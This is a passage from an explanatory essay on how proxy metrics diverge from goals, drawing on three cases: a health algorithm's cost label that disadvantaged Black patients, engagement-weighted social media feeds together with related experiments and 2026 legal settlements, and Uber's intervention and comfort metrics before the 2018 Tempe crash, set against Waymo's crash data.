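By conventional standards, all three models did reasonably well on every outcome, and a developer could have defended choosing any of them. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first label to the last.

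Even the last model falls well short of the 46.5% in the swapping exercise. That exercise used the illnesses patients turned out to have, while a model has to work from last year's claims, which reflect the same unequal access to care. The 46.5% is therefore better read as a measure of the size of the bias than as a result retraining could achieve.

### What the payer wanted

Whether using cost as the label was a measurement error depends on what the people who chose it wanted to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues give the algorithm's stated goal as predicting complex health needs, but they also call the choice of cost "reasonable", because the programme existed partly to save money. The patients in the study were covered by risk-based contracts, under which a health system typically gains or loses money depending on what its patients' care costs. Such a health system may have wanted to predict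 future cost itself. If so, the algorithm did what it was meant to do, and the patients it passed over, like the cardholders in the fraud example, had reason to object to the goal.

Judging by the table, this is only part of the explanation. Care management saves money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and home help. A payer interested only in savings should therefore have preferred the avoidable-cost label, which identified more of the avoidable costs than the total-cost label did. That choice would also have raised the share of Black patients from 14.1% to 21.0%, so a little over half of the gap between the total-cost and chronic-conditions models was a mistake even from the payer's point of view.

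Switching the label from avoidable costs to chronic conditions creates a real conflict of interests, because it would bring in more Black patients but capture about three percentage points less of avoidable costs. Compared with the total-cost label, the chronic-conditions label captured only half a point less, which is within the margin of error. A payer using total cost could therefore have switched to a health label with almost no loss on the spending it could hope to prevent. These figures come from one hospital, and actual savings would be smaller than the avoidable costs because the programme will fail to prevent many hospital stays.

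*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) attributes the failure to gaps in knowledge. It suggests that the data scientists may not have realised how unequal access would affect a cost label, the compliance staff may have lacked the training to audit for it, and the doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect undertreatment. This fits the playbook's worked example, in which the head of the team using the algorithm says that it predicts "risk", and a colleague has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts cost. But researchers had known for at least two decades that American medicine spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. The people involved lacked a reason to connect that fact with the label, and the usual accuracy checks didn't give them one.

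### The developer's response

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, which repeated it on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then kept the inputs and the training process but changed the label to an index that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers kept working with the developer without pay, hoping to build the change into a later version of the product.

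The paper did not name the developer, but press coverage collected in KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. On the day the study appeared, two New York State regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. Government Technology reported that they told the company to show that the algorithm, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory, or to stop using it. They called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

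In Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, UnitedHealth welcomed the researchers' "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost". That was true, but it did not answer the criticism. The company also described the algorithm as "just one of many data elements", according to a copy of the article held by the AI Incident Database. Doctors at the hospital in the study did see other information before deciding whom to enrol, but it corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if patients had been picked at random within each band of scores and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health in each band had been picked.

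### Guidance and rules on clinical algorithms

Later guidance recommends that organisations examine the label. The playbook recommends listing every algorithm in use, comparing each one's actual target with its ideal target, and retraining or dropping those that fail. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A proposal published by Brookings would have regulators test whether an algorithm predicts its ideal target accurately and equitably. They would need only the algorithm's scores, so companies would not have to reveal trade secrets.

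Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which range from flowcharts to complex algorithms, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that hospitals, doctors and insurers must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination from the tools they use. They had until 1 May 2025 to comply, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024). *Medicare 1557 Nondiscrimination Training PY26*, staff training material for the 2026 plan year, still lists the provision.

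The rule puts the duty on whoever uses the tool. Some organisations had asked HHS to make developers share the liability, but it declined, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*. A hospital that buys a cost-prediction tool is therefore responsible for a label it did not choose, although it can refuse to buy the tool or ask for a different label. The duty to look for risky tools covers those whose inputs measure race or another protected characteristic. The algorithm in the 2019 study had no race input, so a hospital could plausibly have met that duty without examining it, though the general ban on discrimination would still have applied. National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* adds that many tools used in health care fall outside the rule's definition, and that much depends on how much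 effort regulators consider reasonable.

It is unclear how many tools still predict cost. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) says that developers "often" design such algorithms to predict future spending. The 2026 review *Toward equitable digital health* still uses cost as its example of a biased proxy for need, but presents it as a widely cited case, not as a finding about current products.

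*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method meant to make choosing a label easier, and tests it on the same three labels: total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. It reports that data on 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, were enough to identify the least biased of the three. Someone still has to propose the candidate labels, and a developer whose data contain only spending will have few to compare.

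## Clicks and watch time as measures of value in social media feeds

A social media feed scores posts every time a user opens the app, and the user's reactions become data for the next round of training. Companies usually say they aim to show people posts they will find valuable. Nobody can observe that value directly, but a company can record every click, comment and second of viewing, which the industry calls engagement. Advertising funds most feeds, so engagement earns money whether or not users are glad they spent the time.

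### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens the app, the software gathers candidate posts and predicts, for each one, the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

The models learn the probabilities from past behaviour, but people at the company decide which actions count and how much.

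Suppose a feed could show a user either a friend's holiday photo or an argument about a new cycle lane. The company gives a like a weight of 1 and is considering two weights for a comment.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts 2 | Score if a comment counts 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Cycle lane argument | 5% | 4% | 0.13 | 1.25 |

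The order reverses once a comment counts for more than five likes. The user's habits and the model's predictions are the same in both columns. All comments also add the same amount to the score, whether they are insulting or kind.

Real feeds are ranked on more than clicks and watch time. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. The weights that Twitter published that spring gave 0.5 to a like, 13.5 to a reply and −369 to a report of abuse, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. Platforms also run A/B tests to find the ranking that keeps the most users coming back. When a comment's weight is chosen this way, it reflects the comment's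 effect on return visits, which may differ from its value to the reader.

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations favoured videos that people clicked on. A click shows that the title and thumbnail attracted the viewer, and uploaders learned to make misleading ones. The YouTube engineer Cristos Goodrow recounts in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018) that he emailed the company's leaders in September 2011 to propose optimising watch time instead. His example was a search for how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it in a minute, while another takes ten minutes, is full of jokes, and may or may not leave the viewer able to tie one. Colleagues from Google's search engine would have ranked the first video higher. Goodrow preferred the second because he thought people who enjoyed themselves would watch more.

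YouTube made the change in March 2012. Views immediately fell by 20%, Goodrow wrote on the company's blog in 2021, but YouTube kept the new metric. It then set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level at the time, and reached it in October of that year.

Watch time was clearly a better proxy than clicks for videos with misleading thumbnails, because viewers leave when they realise they were misled, and the video gets little credit. But a video that solves someone's problem quickly also gets little credit, and the same watch time can come from a delighted viewer or from one who had meant to stop an hour earlier.

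YouTube sometimes overrode the watch-time metric. Goodrow describes how the company stopped recommending tabloid-style videos such as "World's Worst Parents". After three weeks the change had reduced watch time by half a percent, but YouTube kept it, and within three months watch time had recovered and then grown. A team that relied only on a three-week test would have dropped the change. YouTube later began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Since few people answer surveys, it trained a model to predict the missing ratings. These predictions are also a proxy, but they are closer to what viewers value than watch time alone.

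Critics long suspected that optimizing for watch time led viewers step by step to extreme videos. Milli and colleagues cite later studies which found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so some viewers probably already wanted those videos. Some of that research used data from after January 2019, when YouTube began to recommend fewer "borderline" videos, so it can't show whether recommendations had this effect earlier.

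### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the teams building its feed would stop concentrating on relevant content and instead help people have "more meaningful social interactions". He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. The company cited research suggesting that talking with friends does more for wellbeing than passive reading or watching. It also had a commercial reason, according to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* reported on in September 2021. Comments, likes and original posts had declined during 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually leave.

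Facebook turned the goal into points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

A multiplier then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. In practice, an interaction counted as "meaningful" roughly whenever someone typed something.

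According to the *Journal*, Facebook's researchers later found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had changed what they published. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had moved its posts from half negative to 80% negative. This is adversarial Goodhart, in which other people adapt to the metric. It also affected Polish voters who never used Facebook, because they were still exposed to the parties' more negative campaigns.

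Staff proposed corrections, including removing a boost for posts that the software predicted would travel through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for health and civic posts, and in April 2020 a team asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other posts. The team's leader reported afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it materially reduced the interactions score.

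Facebook also surveyed users on whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model to demote the "bad" posts. *The New York Times* reported in November 2020 that a strong version of the model reduced objectionable content but made people open Facebook less often, so the company adopted a weaker one. In both cases, Facebook judged a correction to its engagement metric partly by whether engagement fell.

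Facebook could sometimes reduce harmful content without losing engagement. Its feed ranking initially counted an angry-face reaction as much as five likes. After several smaller cuts, Facebook reduced that weight to zero in September 2020. Citing internal documents, *The Washington Post* reported in October 2021 that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, while their activity did not change.

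A former employee leaked many of these documents, and outsiders can't rerun the tests they describe. Facebook objected that the coverage left out context, and a vice-president of engineering told the *Journal* that people will exploit any optimisation in some way. That is fair in general, but it doesn't explain why Facebook kept a harmful weight for years when removing it had so little downside.

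### Whether clicks show what people want

Defenders of engagement ranking have a serious argument from revealed preference, the economists' term for inferring what people want from what they do. People give up time to watch a video but give up nothing by saying in a survey that they prefer documentaries, so their behaviour may be better evidence of what they want. In Twitter's internal experiments, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with a chronological one, even though anyone could switch.

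Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter ranked highly with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

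The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Users' rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Tweet is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
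| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets the ranking chose. The proxy diverged from their stated preferences on political tweets, where they wanted the ranking's selections less than those in the chronological feed. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and ten tweets on one day provide little evidence about longer-term effects.

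The researchers also simulated a feed ordered by stated preference. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the user wanted more like it, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference may therefore create an echo chamber. However, the simulation used only about twenty tweets per user, half of them picked for engagement, so it couldn't show whether users would welcome civil posts from their opponents.

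Other experiments suggest why people's behaviour differs from their wishes. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid some of about 2,000 Americans to use their phones less and let others set limits on their own use. They estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The remaining 69% gives considerable support to defenders of these metrics, but a metric that counts minutes includes both kinds of use.

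Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found another reason why use can be a poor measure of value in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked American students how much they would need to be paid to give up an app for four weeks. If their peers stayed on, the students wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Yet they would have paid an average of $28 and $10 respectively to have everyone, including themselves, leave. Each student's use was sensible given everyone else's, but counting it as evidence of value treats a net harm as a benefit.

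### What happens when researchers change the feed

The largest test took place during the 2020 American election. Academics working with Meta randomly assigned about 23,000 consenting users on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram to keep their usual feed or receive a chronological one for three months. Andrew Guess and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2023.

The chronological feed reduced the time people spent on Facebook by roughly a fifth. It showed them fewer uncivil posts, but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. It had no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or the other main attitudes measured, so the harm that many critics expected did not appear. Sorting by time also caused problems, because recency is another poor proxy for value.

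This null result doesn't rule out every effect. Milli and colleagues point out that an experiment on individual users can't capture changes in what everyone else posts. The Polish party would have kept writing negative posts whichever feed a participant received. A 2024 letter in *Science* by Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues also showed that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to suppress misinformation, so the comparison was partly with a feed that was not Meta's usual one.

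Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved specific posts instead of changing the whole ranking. Their experiment, published in *Science* in November 2025, ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter). A browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes, and moved them up or down the feed as people browsed. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compare this to roughly three years of change in the American population, but a ten-day experiment can't show whether the effect lasts.

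Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported a longer experiment in *Nature* in February 2026. In 2023 they assigned 4,965 American users of X to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on several issues. Switching from ranked to chronological had no comparable effect, probably because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activist accounts, whose posts kept appearing after the ranking was off. Neither switch changed how people felt about the opposing party.

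That asymmetry helps to explain the 2020 result. Guess and colleagues switched the ranking off for people who had already used it for years, so their experiment shows the effect of removing it but may be weak evidence of its original effect. Together, the experiments give good evidence that ranking changes what people see and how long they stay, and moderate evidence that it can shift some opinions. They give much weaker support to the claim that engagement ranking is a main cause of political division.

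### The 2026 verdicts on platform design

These experiments studied adults and politics, whereas the court cases have mostly concerned children and mental health. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing or operating their platforms, and found that this negligence was a substantial factor in harm to a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%, according to NPR's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

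American law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post, so the court told jurors to disregard the content Kaley had seen. WPXI's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* explains that her lawyers focused on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Meta blamed her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. The jury did not have to find that social media was the only cause, and two of the twelve jurors consistently sided with the companies. The jury therefore faulted the design as a whole without identifying the ranking metric as the defect.

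In June, a judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles social media addiction verdict against Meta and Google, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). KFBK News Radio's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported in July that both companies were appealing. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety, in a case about child predators.

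### The Meta settlement of August 2026

A larger case went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. States accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to be addictive to children and of hiding what it knew. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, by the count in JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The judge approved the deal within hours, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, so the case produced no finding about how Meta's ranking affects children.

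The headline figure of $17 billion is a maximum. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* added up the payment schedules and found $12.19 billion guaranteed and a ceiling of $17.21 billion, with most of the money spread over ten years. Anything above the guaranteed amount depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting equivalent obligations, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the guaranteed sum is about 6% of one year's revenue.

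The main changes for users under 18 appear in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026):

- a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications overnight or during school hours by default
- no display of like counts, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
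- the option of a feed without personalised ranking

EFF's *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement* (2026), a critical reading by a digital rights group, adds that teenagers will be able to turn off autoplay. It also notes that video and audio at least 22 minutes long do not count towards the two hours, unless someone has artificially lengthened them. The settlement's drafters evidently expected people to pad videos to reach the threshold.

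None of the terms described in these two accounts restricts what the default feed may optimise. The daily limit removes Meta's incentive to keep a teenager on the apps for a third hour, but Meta can still rank posts to keep them there for the first two. The content rules keep some posts away from teenagers but don't change how the software ranks the rest. Adults' feeds can stay as they were. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) makes the same criticism in its title.

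Much therefore depends on how many teenagers choose the other feed. In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute said that Meta must remind teenagers of the option every 90 days, but that very few users ever change such defaults. Similarly, at the trial, the states confronted Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, with evidence that few teenagers had used "Take a Break", a safety feature he had promoted in public.

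A 2024 California law bars platforms from giving minors personalised feeds without a parent's consent. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), Meta asked a federal court to block that restriction. Thousands of private cases against social media companies continue, and in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI with a similar claim about chatbots built to increase engagement (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

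The settlement also introduces new metrics. Within a year, the outside age-checking tools that Meta uses must mistake no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds, and 3% of younger teenagers, for adults. EFF objects that the settlement sets no limit on mistaking adults for teenagers. Meta could meet the target by classifying doubtful cases as under 18, and the adults affected would have to appeal.

An independent auditor will check whether Meta carries out the terms, but Bansal and Hendrix report that the auditor's recommendations are mostly non-binding and its findings will probably stay confidential. Cooper wants the auditor to ask young people whether they sleep and concentrate better, because counting the reminders Meta sends wouldn't show whether they help. The settlement doesn't require such questions, but she thinks they could be included in the work plan that the states and the auditor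 still have to agree on.

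## Interventions and ride comfort as measures of safety in self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars want software that seldom hurts anyone, but a small test fleet drives too few miles to measure that directly. In the United States, a little over one person dies in traffic for every 100 million miles driven, and the test fleets of the 2010s covered a few million. So companies counted how often the safety driver in each test car took over, which happened every day. They divided the miles driven by the number of takeovers to get miles per intervention, also called miles per disengagement. This became the public measure of which company was ahead, partly because a California rule dating from 2014 required companies testing there to report their disengagements every year.

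### Why the count misleads

*Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayshi, 2018) reported from internal documents that Uber was having trouble reaching a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, had reported nearly 5,600 miles per intervention in California. Uber was probably well behind, but the companies counted interventions differently. Uber's figure included takeovers for any reason, while Google had told California a year earlier that its figures left out many thousands of routine disengagements, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*.

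A company can also raise its score by moving its cars from a city centre to quiet suburbs. After the crash described below, Uber said that the same software could score very differently depending on where and how a company tested it (quoted in *Uber Metrics for Autonomous Vehicle Performance*).

The count also gives a harmless takeover the same weight as one that prevents a death. Uber separately tracked "critical" interventions, which avoided harm or damage. Figures republished by MyJoyOnline show about 125 miles between critical interventions at the start of February 2017, when the cars averaged roughly one mile between interventions of any kind. So roughly one takeover in a hundred prevented harm or damage. A software update that removed half of the harmless takeovers would have nearly doubled the average miles between interventions without making dangerous situations any less likely.

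The safety driver decides when to intervene. Robbie Miller, a former Uber manager, argued in The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) that counting interventions encourages safety drivers to leave the software in control when they should take over. According to Business Insider, Uber conceded in its 2018 safety report that some of its progress measures had created "perverse incentives".

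### From first detection to impact in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

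| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified her | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Not moving, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
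| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Safety driver takes the wheel |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't track her movement across the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although they trained their safety drivers to expect them.

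Uber told the NTSB that it had added the one-second delay because it feared false alarms, which could make the car swerve or brake violently when it didn't need to. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration of gravity, or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software waited a second while it checked the hazard and the safety driver had a chance to act, but it did not alert the driver that it was waiting. After that second, the car braked if the permitted braking could still prevent a crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

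Earlier braking would have reduced the speed of impact even if it came too late to avoid her. The car covered about 22 metres in the final 1.2 seconds. Braking at a steady 7 m/s² over that distance would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20. This is a best case, since brakes take time to reach full force and Uber also limited how quickly they could do so.

Uber switched off the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking during self-driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its braking system active. In the simulations, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a British test centre's track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle also ended in either a miss or a much slower impact.

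### The person expected to intervene

Uber's design relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to handle emergencies, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone. She was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat beside the driver and recorded unusual events. Uber then gave that task to the driver, who used a simplified tablet. Uber told investigators that the change let it put more test cars on the road. Total mileage grew from one million miles in September 2017 to over three million by the time of the crash, according to another Business Insider article. Smart Cities Dive reported that Miller thought Uber could have cut the fleet by as much as 85% and still collected the safety data it needed.

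The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising drivers poorly and failing to guard against "automation complacency", and it traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Uber's self-driving unit had over 1,000 employees but no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the cameras pointed at drivers.

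Automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails, makes intervention counts less reliable. Research cited by the NTSB found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so the driver becomes a worse observer as the software improves. Miles per intervention can rise because the car makes fewer mistakes, because the driver misses more of them, or both.

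In another warning, days before the crash, Miller emailed Uber's managers that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day" in February, according to Fortune (2018). Uber recorded only 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over the previous 18 months. Miller may have included damage from manual driving, since the email blamed operators as well as the technology.

### The ride comfort target

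Uber also counted "bad experiences", moments when a car braked too hard, jerked or did something else that might startle a passenger (CityLab, 2018). In one week of March 2017, its cars averaged two miles between bad experiences on a Tempe route.

In November 2017, a product manager asked engineers to develop "rider-experience metrics" and set a limit of one bad experience per ride for a big demonstration, according to internal documents seen by Business Insider. Two days later, several engineers emailed to say they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They said this was for safety, because a sudden manoeuvre could surprise other drivers, and in a real emergency the safety driver should already have taken over. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

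The target, the email and their order are documented. The causal link between them is an inference, though some insiders also made it. Matousek and Bort report in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that the decision was partly motivated by a wish to impress Uber's new chief executive with a smooth ride. Both this and the engineers' stated reason are plausible. In 25 of the 37 recorded crashes and incidents, another driver had hit the Uber car from behind, and sudden braking may have surprised some of those drivers. Because both motives favoured the same change, we can't tell from the documents how much each one mattered. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* mainly blames the way Uber used safety drivers and treats the software as secondary.

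### False alarms and missed hazards

The engineers faced a trade-off, and a comfort metric can measure only one side of it. In a hypothetical example, a fleet meets ten real emergencies in a million miles, and its developers can program the cars either to brake at once or to wait a second to confirm the danger.

| Per million miles | Brake at once | Wait a second |
|---|---|---|
| Needless hard stops | 1,000 | 50 |
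| Real emergencies in which the car brakes in time | 10 | 6 |
| Real emergencies left to the safety driver | 0 | 4 |
| Hard stops that passengers feel | 1,010 | 56 |

Waiting makes the comfort score 18 times better. The score even improves slightly when the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, because a hard stop counts as a bad experience even if it saves someone's life.

If safety drivers handle 95% of the emergencies left to them, waiting causes one serious crash every five million miles. A fleet that drove three million miles, as Uber's did, would have a 55% chance of having no such crash. Its managers would probably see a much smoother ride and no sign of harm.

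Waiting could still be safer overall, because it prevents 950 needless stops. It is safer if more than one in 4,750 of those stops would have caused an equally serious crash. But if distracted drivers catch only half of the emergencies, the waiting car has two serious crashes per million miles, and more than one in 475 needless stops would have to cause such a crash for waiting to be safer. The comfort score doesn't measure how dangerous needless stops are or how alert the drivers are, and the decision depends on both.

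When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had put a second employee back in each car, installed a system to detect inattentive drivers, turned on Volvo's emergency braking and removed the one-second delay. It reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't show that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

### Waymo's crash rates

Uber asked the research organisation RAND for advice while developing its safety framework. Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* (2018) explains that RAND distinguished "leading" measures, which correlate with safety, from "lagging" ones such as collisions. Lagging measures track safety more directly but require far more miles of driving. Waymo has now driven enough miles to compare its crashes with those of human drivers.

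Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the main peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They calculated Waymo's rate from the crashes it must report to the federal road safety regulator, over 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. They based the human rate on police-reported crashes on ordinary streets in the same cities, and raised the injury figures to allow for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death (95% confidence interval: 39% to 99%). By June 2025, Waymo's safety page covered 96 million miles and reported 91% fewer of these crashes and 80% fewer crashes causing any injury.

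Data on crash injuries and deaths are much better evidence of safety than an intervention count. They include harm to people inside and outside the car, and they don't depend on a safety driver's judgement or on who was at fault. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. This counted as a fatal crash involving a Waymo.

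There is still little evidence on deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The comparison also has weaknesses that more miles won't remove. Waymo supplies the mileage and its staff did the analysis. Matching by city and road type can't fully account for differences in routes, weather and time of day. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a careful driver in a new car.

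Philip Koopman and William Widen, in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), object to relying on an average at all, because a fleet could reduce total harm while shifting risk onto a vulnerable group or breaking traffic laws that people reasonably expect it to follow. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin. No child was hurt, so a crash rate would not have revealed the problem.

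### California drops the intervention count

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that remove disengagement reporting. Some of the rules took effect at once and others follow in stages, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The reports included precautionary takeovers and never covered cars operating under deployment permits.

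Miles per disengagement is still used even though it has lost official support. In its last reports under the old rules, the DMV warned that the figures were not meant for comparing companies. A month later, Consumer Watchdog's *Uber License to Kill* (2026) used them to compare Waymo, which drove nearly 20,000 miles per disengagement, with Nuro, another developer, which drove fewer than 700.

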